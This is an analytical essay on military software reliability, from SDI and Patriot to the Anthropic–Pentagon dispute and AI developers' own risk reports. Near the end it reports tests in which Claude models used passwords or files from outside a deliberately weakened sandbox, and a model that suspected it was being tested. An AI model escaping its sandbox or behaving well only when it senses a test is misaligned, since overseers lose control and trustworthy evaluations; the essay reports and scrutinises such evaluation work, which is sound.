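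More testing helps less with software than with most machines. If a bridge holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, engineers can assume that it will hold 15, because steel responds smoothly to weight. A program that copes with 10 targets and with 20 may fail at 15, because one condition in the code sends it down a path that nobody has tried. In mathematical terms, the functions that describe its behaviour are not continuous, so testers can't safely fill in the gaps between their tests. Trying every case is hopeless too. A program whose behaviour depends on 60 independent yes-or-no conditions has

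2⁶⁰ ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁸

combinations, and at a million tests a second it would take more than 36,000 years to run them all. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, which restates the case for testing in real use, gives an example from 2007. Six F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line for the first time, and their computers crashed.

In a message published in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (1985), an email digest about computer failures, Parnas claimed that nobody could know that the program worked. He called this a "weaker and safer" claim than saying that nobody could write it. He was less careful with reporters and told one that SDI research was going to fail, which goes further than his technical argument does.

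Commander James Offutt, the SDI official who received the resignation letter, told Mohr it was "probably true" that current programming methods wouldn't be reliable enough. He said that the research was meant to find better ones and that simulation could provide realistic tests. Martin Moore, a software analyst at RCA, raised a harder objection in the RISKS Forum. He had written most of the central computer's software for the system that destroys stray rockets at Cape Canaveral. Nobody can fully test that system either, yet Moore considered the risk of failure acceptably low. His example shows that there is sometimes good reason to trust software that can't be fully tested. But the strongest part of Parnas's case is that a missile defence would face an opponent trying to fool the computer, and the Cape Canaveral system has no such opponent.

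### "Good for my laboratory"

In his resignation letter, Parnas predicted that the programme would easily find experts who disagreed with him. He wrote that many researchers saw SDI as a "pot of gold" and as a puzzle that was fun to work on. In a 1987 interview with Peace Magazine, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, he said that scientists who knew the defence Reagan had described "isn't real" had repeatedly told him SDI was good for their laboratory or company. He also said that old friends had written to suggest that any way of getting more money for their research was legitimate.

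We have these admissions only from Parnas, who named nobody and was by then campaigning against SDI. They would be valuable if we knew who had made them, because they embarrass the people who did. Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day with the panel in August 1985, gives some independent support in the RISKS Forum. He recalled Richard Lipton, a panel member from Princeton, asking why software researchers showed so little imagination. Lipton said that physicists offered a few billion dollars would promise to improve their lasers a billionfold, while computer scientists wouldn't promise to improve software production even tenfold or a hundredfold. He was complaining about his colleagues' caution, but his remark also shows he knew that researchers make large promises when offered large budgets.

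Parnas resigned against his financial interest, giving up his fee and expecting to lose all his military contracts. He kept the contracts, but he could not have known that he would. He also gained wide attention, and because he had spent his career trying to make software dependable, he stood to benefit if the public learned how hard that is. In 1985 he said that his objections weren't ideological. By 1987 he had decided that the US military was "not a force for security in the world", though he said that SDI itself had helped open his eyes. Readers can check his argument about testing without knowing his interests or politics.

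### What the Eastport panel found

The remaining members met for 17 days that summer. They reported in December that the computers and battle-management software were "within the capabilities" of technologies that could be developed within several years, although nobody had yet designed the system.

The panel and Parnas, its former member, largely agreed about the designs that existed in 1985. The panel had looked at some of the ten that contractors drew up that year. The contractors had arranged the sensors and weapons first and left the software, which they expected to cost less than 5% of the total, to be added later. The panel judged these designs unlikely to succeed because they needed excessively sophisticated software that nobody could test adequately. According to Horning, its members also accepted Parnas's view that existing methods could not produce the software envisaged in the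 Fletcher Report, the earlier government study that the contractors had followed.

The panel proposed instead that small groups of satellites work mostly by themselves. In its simulations, weapons that chose their own targets during the launch phase needed only about 20% more shots than perfectly coordinated ones. The software would be simpler, and engineers could test one group and infer how the rest would perform. The panel compared this to testing America's nuclear missiles. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners can expect about four-fifths of the force to do so, because one missile's failure doesn't usually cause another's.

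That inference holds only if failures are independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 warheads must pass three layers of defence and that each layer stops 90% of them. If the layers fail independently, about 10 warheads get through:

10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10

If the same programming error or decoy defeats all three layers, the 1,000 that pass the first also pass the other two. The panel recognised this danger and proposed that different companies write different software for the same job. It also recommended research into how often separate teams make the same mistakes, so it did not yet know how much protection this would give.

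In a section on the limits of software research, the panel wrote that people can predict the feasibility of a software design fairly accurately only if they have already built something quite similar. Nobody had built anything like SDI, so by that standard the panel's own conclusion was an informed opinion. The standard also counts against Parnas's forecast that the research would fail, but it supports his claim that nobody could know whether the software would work.

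The panel included university professors, two Office of Naval Research officials, an employee of a technology company and a retired general who worked for a consultancy. Its members had an interest in SDI's budget because they recommended prototypes, university research, centres for computers with many processors working together and a standing panel of scientific advisers. Charles Seitz of Caltech, who helped write and edit the report, had designed a well-known computer of that kind. But the panel criticised contractors who might have employed its members, and it told SDI not to expect a breakthrough in software research, although promising one would have served its financial interests better.

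The panel's instructions probably influenced its conclusion more than money did. The programme had asked it "to devise an appropriate" computing response, and so assumed that one existed. Horning thought the panel's members were able and honest, but he noticed that they treated almost everything as negotiable except the need to produce a system, including how reliable it had to be. Seitz and a colleague told him they wouldn't be satisfied with a report that ignored Parnas's objections, and the minutes even called the critics an unpaid "red team", a group that looks for a plan's weaknesses. But a member who concluded that no adequate system was possible had little to contribute to a panel assigned to devise one, and Parnas, the one member who did conclude that, had left.

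### Two replies to Parnas

In July 1985 Seitz told the Los Angeles Times that he wasn't convinced SDI was "either feasible or infeasible". Later that year, in a public debate with Parnas at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he argued that programmers could build the software. He proposed organising it as a hierarchy, like a military chain of command, in which each level summarises its information for the level above. Programmers could then write and test the software in small pieces. Seitz may have changed his mind because of the summer's work, or because he was now defending a report he had helped to write.

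Bowyer concludes that Seitz never refuted Parnas, because Parnas had argued that nobody could test the system and Seitz replied that somebody could build it. This is slightly unfair to the panel, which had written at length about testing. Its plan to test one group of satellites at a time answers part of Parnas's objection. So does its plan for software that keeps working despite errors, since such software needs fewer repairs during the battle. But under either plan, the designers still would not know what the Soviet Union would do.

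John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, disputed Parnas's position on different grounds. In his working notes, *Computing for SDI* (1985), he wrote that no law of computer science prevents people from making such programs reliable, and that a defence can deter an attack without being perfect. A defence that might stop anywhere between a tenth and nine-tenths of the warheads would be a poor shelter, because the people behind it couldn't count on it, but it could still deter an attack because Soviet planners couldn't rely on destroying their chosen targets.

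The Eastport panel set a similar goal for an early system, which it did not expect to be "near-perfect". Parnas was responding to Reagan's more ambitious goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete, so he and McCarthy could both be right. Much of the answer depended on who set the requirement, as it did with the accuracy that the Air Force demanded of its first long-range missile.

McCarthy's comparison with AT&T's telephone-switching software is less convincing. He noted that it worked when AT&T turned it on, although nobody had tested it end to end. But engineers could repair it after it went into service, and callers weren't trying to defeat it. His July notes suggest that it was about 10 million instructions long, while his August draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985), gives a figure of close to 50 million lines. Parnas replied that McCarthy was criticising a paper he hadn't read. McCarthy admitted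 that he didn't know the software-engineering literature.

McCarthy also accused SDI's critics of exaggerating their authority to support a cause they favoured for other reasons. He himself said he hoped SDI would work, and he expected it to depend heavily on mathematical proofs that programs are correct, a subject he had helped to found. There is no sign that he wanted SDI money. Neither McCarthy's point about deterrence nor Parnas's argument about testing depends on the politics of the man making it.

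Congress later asked its Office of Technology Assessment to study the question. The advisers for the office's report, *SDI* (1988), included Parnas, Seitz, and executives from Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas, but the office wrote the conclusions itself. It found that dependable software would be "a formidable challenge" because realistic testing was so difficult. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported that the system would probably fail catastrophically on first use, though the office itself wrote only of a "significant probability" of such a failure. The office had no contract to win, and its conclusions were closer to Parnas's view than to Seitz's.

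An American Physical Society panel was pessimistic about SDI's wider technology. Computers and People (1987) reported that five of its 17 members came from weapons laboratories. Those laboratories could gain from SDI, which makes the members' doubts more persuasive. But the panel's forecast that critical parts would not be feasible before 2000 also left room for many more years of research.

### An institute to advise the programme

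SDI's managers wanted more technical advice, so the Defense Department proposed an SDI Institute to evaluate new technology and work out how the parts of the system would fit together. A private organisation would run it with government money, starting with about 50 professionals and perhaps growing to 300. The Pentagon already had an independent test office, but the institute would advise on designs long before there was a weapon to test.

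At Congress's request, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government, asked outsiders whether this arrangement would produce independent advice. For its 1986 report, *Strategic Defense Initiative Program*, it questioned 11 consultants who had no part in the proposal and the heads of nine similar research centres that already worked for the Defense Department.

| Plan for the institute | What the experts thought | What the Defense Department did |
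|---|---|---|
| SDI's managers alone would review proposals to run it | Nine of the 11 consultants wanted some form of peer review | Kept its plan, but said it would consider outside review if needed |
| SDI's director could veto the institute's president and technical heads | All nine centre heads said a veto over staff would compromise independence. Six of the 11 consultants said it would or probably would | Limited the veto to the president |
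| No fixed share of the budget for research the institute chose itself | The centre heads said guaranteed money for such research generally strengthens independence | Promised some money, but left the amount to later negotiations |
| Staff could take any job after leaving | The centre heads saw no threat to independence | Made no change |

The centre heads explained that independent research lets their staff examine questions a sponsor doesn't think of or doesn't want to ask. An institute without that freedom could honestly answer every question from SDI's managers and still never study the most important question. The Eastport panel had wanted SDI's outside experts to be independent of the major contractors. That would remove one conflict of interest, but the experts would still depend on the programme for money.

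The centre heads also had a stake. None of their centres restricted the jobs staff could take after leaving, so a new rule for the institute might have spread to them. Their view that no such rule was necessary therefore carries less weight than their criticism of the veto. They had more standing to object to the veto because only one of the nine centres had a sponsor that could reject its leaders.

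### Patriot in two wars

Automated missile defence was tested in combat in early 1991, when crews of the Patriot, an Army missile system made by Raytheon, fired at Scud missiles that Iraq had launched at Saudi Arabia and Israel. The Army first said that Patriot had succeeded in more than 80% of engagements in Saudi Arabia and more than 50% in Israel, but after a review it lowered these figures to more than 70% and more than 40%. *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, found that only about 9% of engagements had the strongest kind of evidence that a warhead had been destroyed or disabled, such as Patriot fragments in a recovered Scud.

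Patriot did not necessarily fail in the other 91% of engagements. In many cases nobody had collected the data needed to tell, and the auditors concluded that no one could say for certain how well the system had performed. But the Army had an interest in defending the weapon and Raytheon had an interest in selling it, and the Army presented its figures with much more confidence than its evidence justified. The Army itself had high confidence in only about a quarter of the engagements.

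In one undisputed failure, on 25 February 1991, Patriot did not stop a Scud that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery there had been running for over 100 hours, and a small timing error in its software had grown until the radar looked for the Scud in the wrong place. The designers hadn't expected crews to run the system for so long. Corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. Programmers could at least repair Patriot between attacks, which they couldn't have done during the single half-hour battle that SDI was meant to fight.

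In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, writes that automation had changed the job of Patriot crews from operating the system to supervising it, but the Army still trained them mainly in fixed drills. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the machine, with little practice in recognising when it was wrong. Tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles, and the Army had not solved the problem.

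On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen, after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The crews had the authority to stop an engagement, but they had little time and misleading information, and were poorly prepared to question the system.

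Hawley's profession gains when an army invests in training and human performance. But he was criticising his own employer, and the misidentifications of aircraft are documented. An army that believed its missiles had stopped most of the Scuds in 1991 had less reason to ask whether its crews could tell when the machine was wrong.

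## What do armed forces and their suppliers gain from their answers about human control of weapons?

Armed forces and their suppliers claim both that a person will always remain in control of weapons and that combat is becoming too fast for any person to control. Both claims can be true if they concern different weapons, such as an armed drone and a missile interceptor, but they conflict when applied to the same weapon.

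The US Department of Defense has expressed support for both human involvement in weapons and autonomy. In February 2026 it said it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, has also said that it needs a partner for autonomy, including in the Golden Dome missile shield.

| Who is speaking (2026) | What they say | What they gain if others believe it |
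|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon, on weapons in general | It does not want weapons without human involvement | Public acceptance, and less demand for outside limits |
| The US military, on the war with Iran | People make the final decisions when it uses AI | Legal cover, because a person answers for each strike |
| Emil Michael, on autonomous systems | The Pentagon needs a partner for autonomy | AI without a supplier's restrictions |
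| Anthropic, an AI company | AI is not yet reliable enough for weapons with nobody in the loop | A reputation for caution, and less risk of blame for an accident |
| Critics of AI targeting | Targeting may become too fast for people to check | A stronger case for limits |

The statement about Iran reported in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* also suits suppliers. If an officer approved a strike, investigators may look at the officer's mistakes before the software. Suppliers also have money at stake. President Trump's 2025 budget law includes $145 million for AI-powered counter-drone systems, according to Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026).

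The Pentagon is creating an organisation with a lasting stake in autonomy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the US Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and its planners want it to begin operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a four-star commander, new career fields in robotics and powers to buy equipment. Officers who make their careers there will gain from autonomous weapons, much as bomber pilots did from bombers.

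In their memo, the planners argue from cost, since cheap drones can destroy expensive weapons, and not from the claim that war is too fast for people. A cheap drone can still have an operator. The risk is that armed forces will buy the drones first and let those purchases determine their decisions about human control. In *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) raised that possibility about an earlier programme to buy drones in large numbers.

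### "All lawful purposes"

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows these interests in unusual detail because a lawsuit made private emails and memos public. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

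According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported that the Pentagon wanted the same freedom, which officials also called "all lawful purposes", from four leading AI companies.

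The Pentagon had practical reasons for this demand. A senior official told Axios that the two prohibited categories had large grey areas, and that the military couldn't negotiate every use with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly refusing a task. Michael later told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. An officer facing an incoming missile wouldn't have time to make that call.

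However, the district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any power over operations beyond its terms of use. Those terms were contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them or switching off a deployed model. It also couldn't see what the military asked Claude.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from military business. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without its restrictions.

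Amodei refused on 26 February, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that today's most capable AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, which leave people out of the loop. He did not object to such weapons in principle, and wrote that they "may prove critical" to national defence. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. His objection to mass surveillance rested mainly on democratic values.

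### Was the refusal a statement against interest?

The $200 million, a ceiling spread over two years, was the smaller part of the money Anthropic put at risk by refusing. The company told the court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A company suing over its losses has reason to estimate them generously, but Amodei accepted a serious financial cost, since he knew about the threatened designation when he refused.

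Anthropic also had something to gain from refusing. It presents itself as taking the dangers of AI seriously, and backing down in public would have damaged that reputation. Axios reported unease among its engineers about working with the Pentagon, so refusing may have helped it keep them. An accident with a weapon that ran on Claude could also have hurt the company badly. In a memo of 2 March, Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its "own public relations", though he had a stake too, as the official whose terms the company had just rejected.

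The private emails are evidence that Anthropic did not invent the reliability argument for the public. Amodei had already told Michael during the negotiations that Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. In an email of 15 January he wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of "how these particular models behave". Anthropic had little public credit to gain from a private email, although a technical objection is also a tactful one to raise with a customer.

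Anthropic might have refused even if its models had been reliable, which weakens the statement more. It told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". To use invented figures, such a company might call its models unreliable 90% of the time when they are and 30% of the time when they aren't. The likelihood ratio would then be 3, which would move an undecided listener to 75% belief that the models are unreliable. The statement would therefore be weaker evidence than the vendor's admission in the earlier example.

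The cost of the refusal is therefore better evidence that Amodei was sincere than that he was right. His public statement gave no failure rates, so readers could not check his claim. The Pentagon could check it more easily, because it evaluates each new Claude model before approving it for operations. It could have given the model realistic targeting problems and counted the errors.

Anthropic's offer of joint research leaves it a way back into the market. The answer "not yet, and not without more research" suits organisations that do research, and this research would have given Anthropic a part in developing future weapons. A careful engineer would also propose more research if the models were unreliable but improving.

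The choices of Anthropic's competitors don't settle the question either. OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift their ordinary restrictions for unclassified military work, and OpenAI announced a new Pentagon deal as Anthropic's relationship with the department collapsed. Amodei told employees that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater", but he was describing a rival that had just won the business. A supplier may accept broader terms because its model is more reliable, because it trusts the Pentagon more or because it wants the contract. The official who spoke to Axios conceded that the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses, which deserves some weight because it weakened the Pentagon's bargaining position.

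### What the courts decided

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then formally designated it as one under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin set one of them aside on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. Her reasons included an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth had formally declared the company a risk. "I think we are very close here," Michael wrote about the contract.

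A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority read a 2018 law to cover any supplier that might manipulate a product to deny its use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's view that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, while Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

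On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Krumins and Ligon (2026) list the case as ongoing in November. Meanwhile, the second designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

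Much of the government's case concerned who should have authority. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote, as quoted by MeriTalk, that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* about the uncertainty that arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Someone could accept both arguments and still doubt that the AI is reliable enough to choose targets.

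The government's other argument partly supports that doubt. Michael warned in his memo that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that their behaviour might drift. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at an appeals court hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other such models. If the Pentagon finds these models too unpredictable for it to trust their makers, it also has reason to be cautious about letting any of them fire a weapon. However, it made this argument to justify excluding a supplier, which suited its interests.

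### What counts as human involvement

Even if the Pentagon doesn't want weapons without human involvement, a contract that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare could restrict it, partly because its own rule on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, may be less strict. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target.

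A commander could satisfy that wording by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target, then launching a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive also exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects such as missiles and not people.

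These are real safeguards, and judgement exercised before a launch can matter more than hurried approval afterwards. But "human involvement" covers so many arrangements that the Pentagon could keep its promise while deploying weapons that nobody can stop after launch. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and thinks the Pentagon's definitions need an update.

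The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directive, but it needs a supplier's consent to change a contract. Under "all lawful uses", the only limits left would be those the government sets for itself. Congress could add limits by law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. The panel's approval alone doesn't bind the Pentagon.

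### How much of the speed is a choice?

The claim that combat is too fast for people is strongest for missile defence. Golden Dome faces the same short deadlines as the shield planned in the 1980s, so people could authorise it in advance to fire but could not approve each shot. More staff would not help much, because the attacker sets the pace.

Michael has a stake in saying that Golden Dome needs autonomy, but the physics independently supports at least part of the claim. It gives less support for removing restrictions on a general-purpose model like Claude. Patriot used purpose-built software instead, and its attacks on friendly aircraft show that a machine's decisions can be wrong even when people have too little time to check them.

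An air force bombing buildings usually has more control over the pace. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports on a hearing in Washington on 16 September. Critics there also said that people may not keep up, but they meant it as a warning. They have no interest in selling autonomous weapons, so their agreement about speed is more credible than another supplier's endorsement would be. But they do have an interest in limits and may exaggerate the danger, so their warning needs evidence too.

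A rough calculation shows how much can depend on staffing. Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets a day and that 20 officers check them in eight-hour shifts:

20 officers × 480 minutes ÷ 1,000 targets = 9.6 minutes per target

In a hypothetical case, if 20 officers check 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift, each target gets just under 10 minutes. With 100 officers, or with only 200 targets, each would get 48 minutes. A commander who says there is no time to check may also have decided how many targets to strike and how many people to employ. In that case, "people can't keep up" partly means "we have chosen not to slow down or hire more people".

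There can be good reasons for that choice. A mobile missile launcher may drive away while officers are checking, and an enemy with faster machines might attack first. Officials told CNN that the United States must not fall behind in adopting AI in case it has to fight China. But this is an argument that speed is worth the extra mistakes, and whether it holds depends on how many targets would escape during the check and how many wrong targets the check would catch. An armed force could measure both in exercises. It would learn more by testing reviewers at several speeds than only at the pace its commanders already prefer.

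### A ship and a school

In the spring of 2026 the US military came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 18 September 2026). The intelligence report claimed that the ship, then in the Middle East during the war with Iran, was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) adds that an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo.

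Armed troops were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes an anonymous CNN source as saying that the report "almost started a war". The source may have wanted the military to adopt AI more slowly, and nobody can know how China would have responded to a boarding.

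People did stop the operation, so the case is some evidence that human oversight can work. But it is weak support for simply having a human in the loop, because the analyst was in the loop and passed the error on. Everyone who then relied on the report could have approved the next step conscientiously and still been wrong. People caught the error by going back to the original evidence, which they would not have had time to do in a missile attack.

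One success also isn't enough to calculate a success rate. The military would have to count the errors that nobody caught, which are harder to find. It could plant false reports in exercises without telling the reviewers, then record how many they noticed and how long they took to notice them.

In late February a US missile hit an Iranian elementary school, and critics soon blamed AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, who blamed humans. Blaming humans protects the military's AI programmes and their suppliers, though it reflects badly on the military itself. Blaming AI would have strengthened the critics' case for limiting its use.

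Investigators found that somebody had missed an analyst's note that the target was a school, and that the military's computer systems did not share data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times. A person who makes the final decision without seeing such a note has the authority to stop the strike but no reason to do so. The official assurance that humans make the final decisions may well have been true, but human control of that kind would not have protected the children in the school.

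Supporters of AI can argue from the inquiry that better software might have connected the systems and found the note. That is plausible, and acting on it would also bring more business to the companies that sell such software. The military could test the claim fairly by giving the old records to reviewers with and without the new software, including cases in which the software is wrong.

### What Trump and Xi said

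The presidents of the United States and China discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

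Both governments could use these statements to reassure their publics and present themselves as responsible, and each would benefit if the other slowed down. A government would say it intended to keep people in control even if it planned to automate quietly, so the statements are almost no evidence of its real plans. On 30 November the Pentagon officials planning the Autonomous Warfare Command issued their memo of deadlines. The memo doesn't contradict Bessent, since "involved" could describe a commander who only decides when to launch.

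Outsiders would learn more from a written agreement if it specified which decisions a person must make and how much time that person must have. It would still be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update after an inspection can let a drone that needed an operator's approval attack without it.

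## What do AI developers, their customers and their critics gain from their answers about control?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now publish their own judgements of how dangerous those models are. These judgements are partly claims about whether human oversight is feasible, because a developer that calls a model's risk low usually relies on its tests to reveal dangerous behaviour and on its staff to stop it. The developer also sells the model, and a high rating could delay its release and alarm customers, so the developer has an interest in rating the risk low.

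Anthropic, the company that refused the Pentagon's terms, features heavily in this dispute because it publishes long risk reports and lets outsiders review them. Critics can quote more from Anthropic than from a company that publishes little, so a long list of its known faults doesn't show that its rivals have fewer.

### How Anthropic rated its own models

In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic considered whether its models could automate research, and rated the risk of a resulting catastrophe "very low". METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished material. METR (2026) agreed with the rating but thought Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. Part of that evidence was an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted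 one missing answer as a "no".

The miscount may have been a slip. METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had asked whether a model could fully automate research, and had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research long before then. METR accepted the rating largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

Anthropic published its next report in August. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter related to chemical and biological weapons. These disclosures went against Anthropic's interest, because customers and regulators could hold them against the company.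 In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely, credits Anthropic with alarming disclosures that it did not have to make. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected to hear about all of them. The praise assumes, as Mowshowitz openly states, that Anthropic didn't leave out the worst.

In November, Anthropic again chose "low", this time for the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) describes one of the tests behind the rating. Anthropic ran its models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced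 suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The model could have reached the 3.1% figure by behaving well because it suspected a test.

"Low" is also hard to prove wrong, because it doesn't specify a probability. Two people could read the same test results, agree that the risk was one in a thousand, and disagree about whether that is low.

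### Just under two

Anthropic's safety policy contains one numerical threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities improving at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the change, as opposed to, say, faster growth in computing power.

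Faster research leaves less time for oversight. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer finishes a new model every eight months and outsiders need four months to test one. The testers then finish with four months to spare. If the developer works twice as fast, the next model arrives on the day they finish, and any delay puts them permanently behind. The research itself also becomes harder to check. Anthropic wrote in August that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code the company added to its own products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). If a fault in that code affects the next model's training, the people responsible have to find it in code they didn't write.

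People could still control the research by choosing its direction or stopping it. But they need to know how fast it is moving, and the company's own employees are best placed to know that.

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that Anthropic showed to METR. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from other figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

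A speed-up of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold of two, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. Anthropic could defend its public statement because its best estimate was below two, but the statement would have left readers more confident than the company was that it hadn't crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It disagreed about the threshold, and considered it plausible that those models had already crossed it.

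It isn't obvious that self-interest explains the wording. A company that crosses its own warning line has to explain what it will do next, which gives it a reason to stay below the line. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and a larger figure would have appealed to investors, who like to hear that a company is speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning getting AI to improve AI. Ordinary caution about an uncertain estimate would also explain the sentence, but not why it leaves out the doubt.

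### What METR found, and what readers could check

Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR the test scores of unreleased models, internal measurements from its training runs and interviews with its researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or three times the old one.

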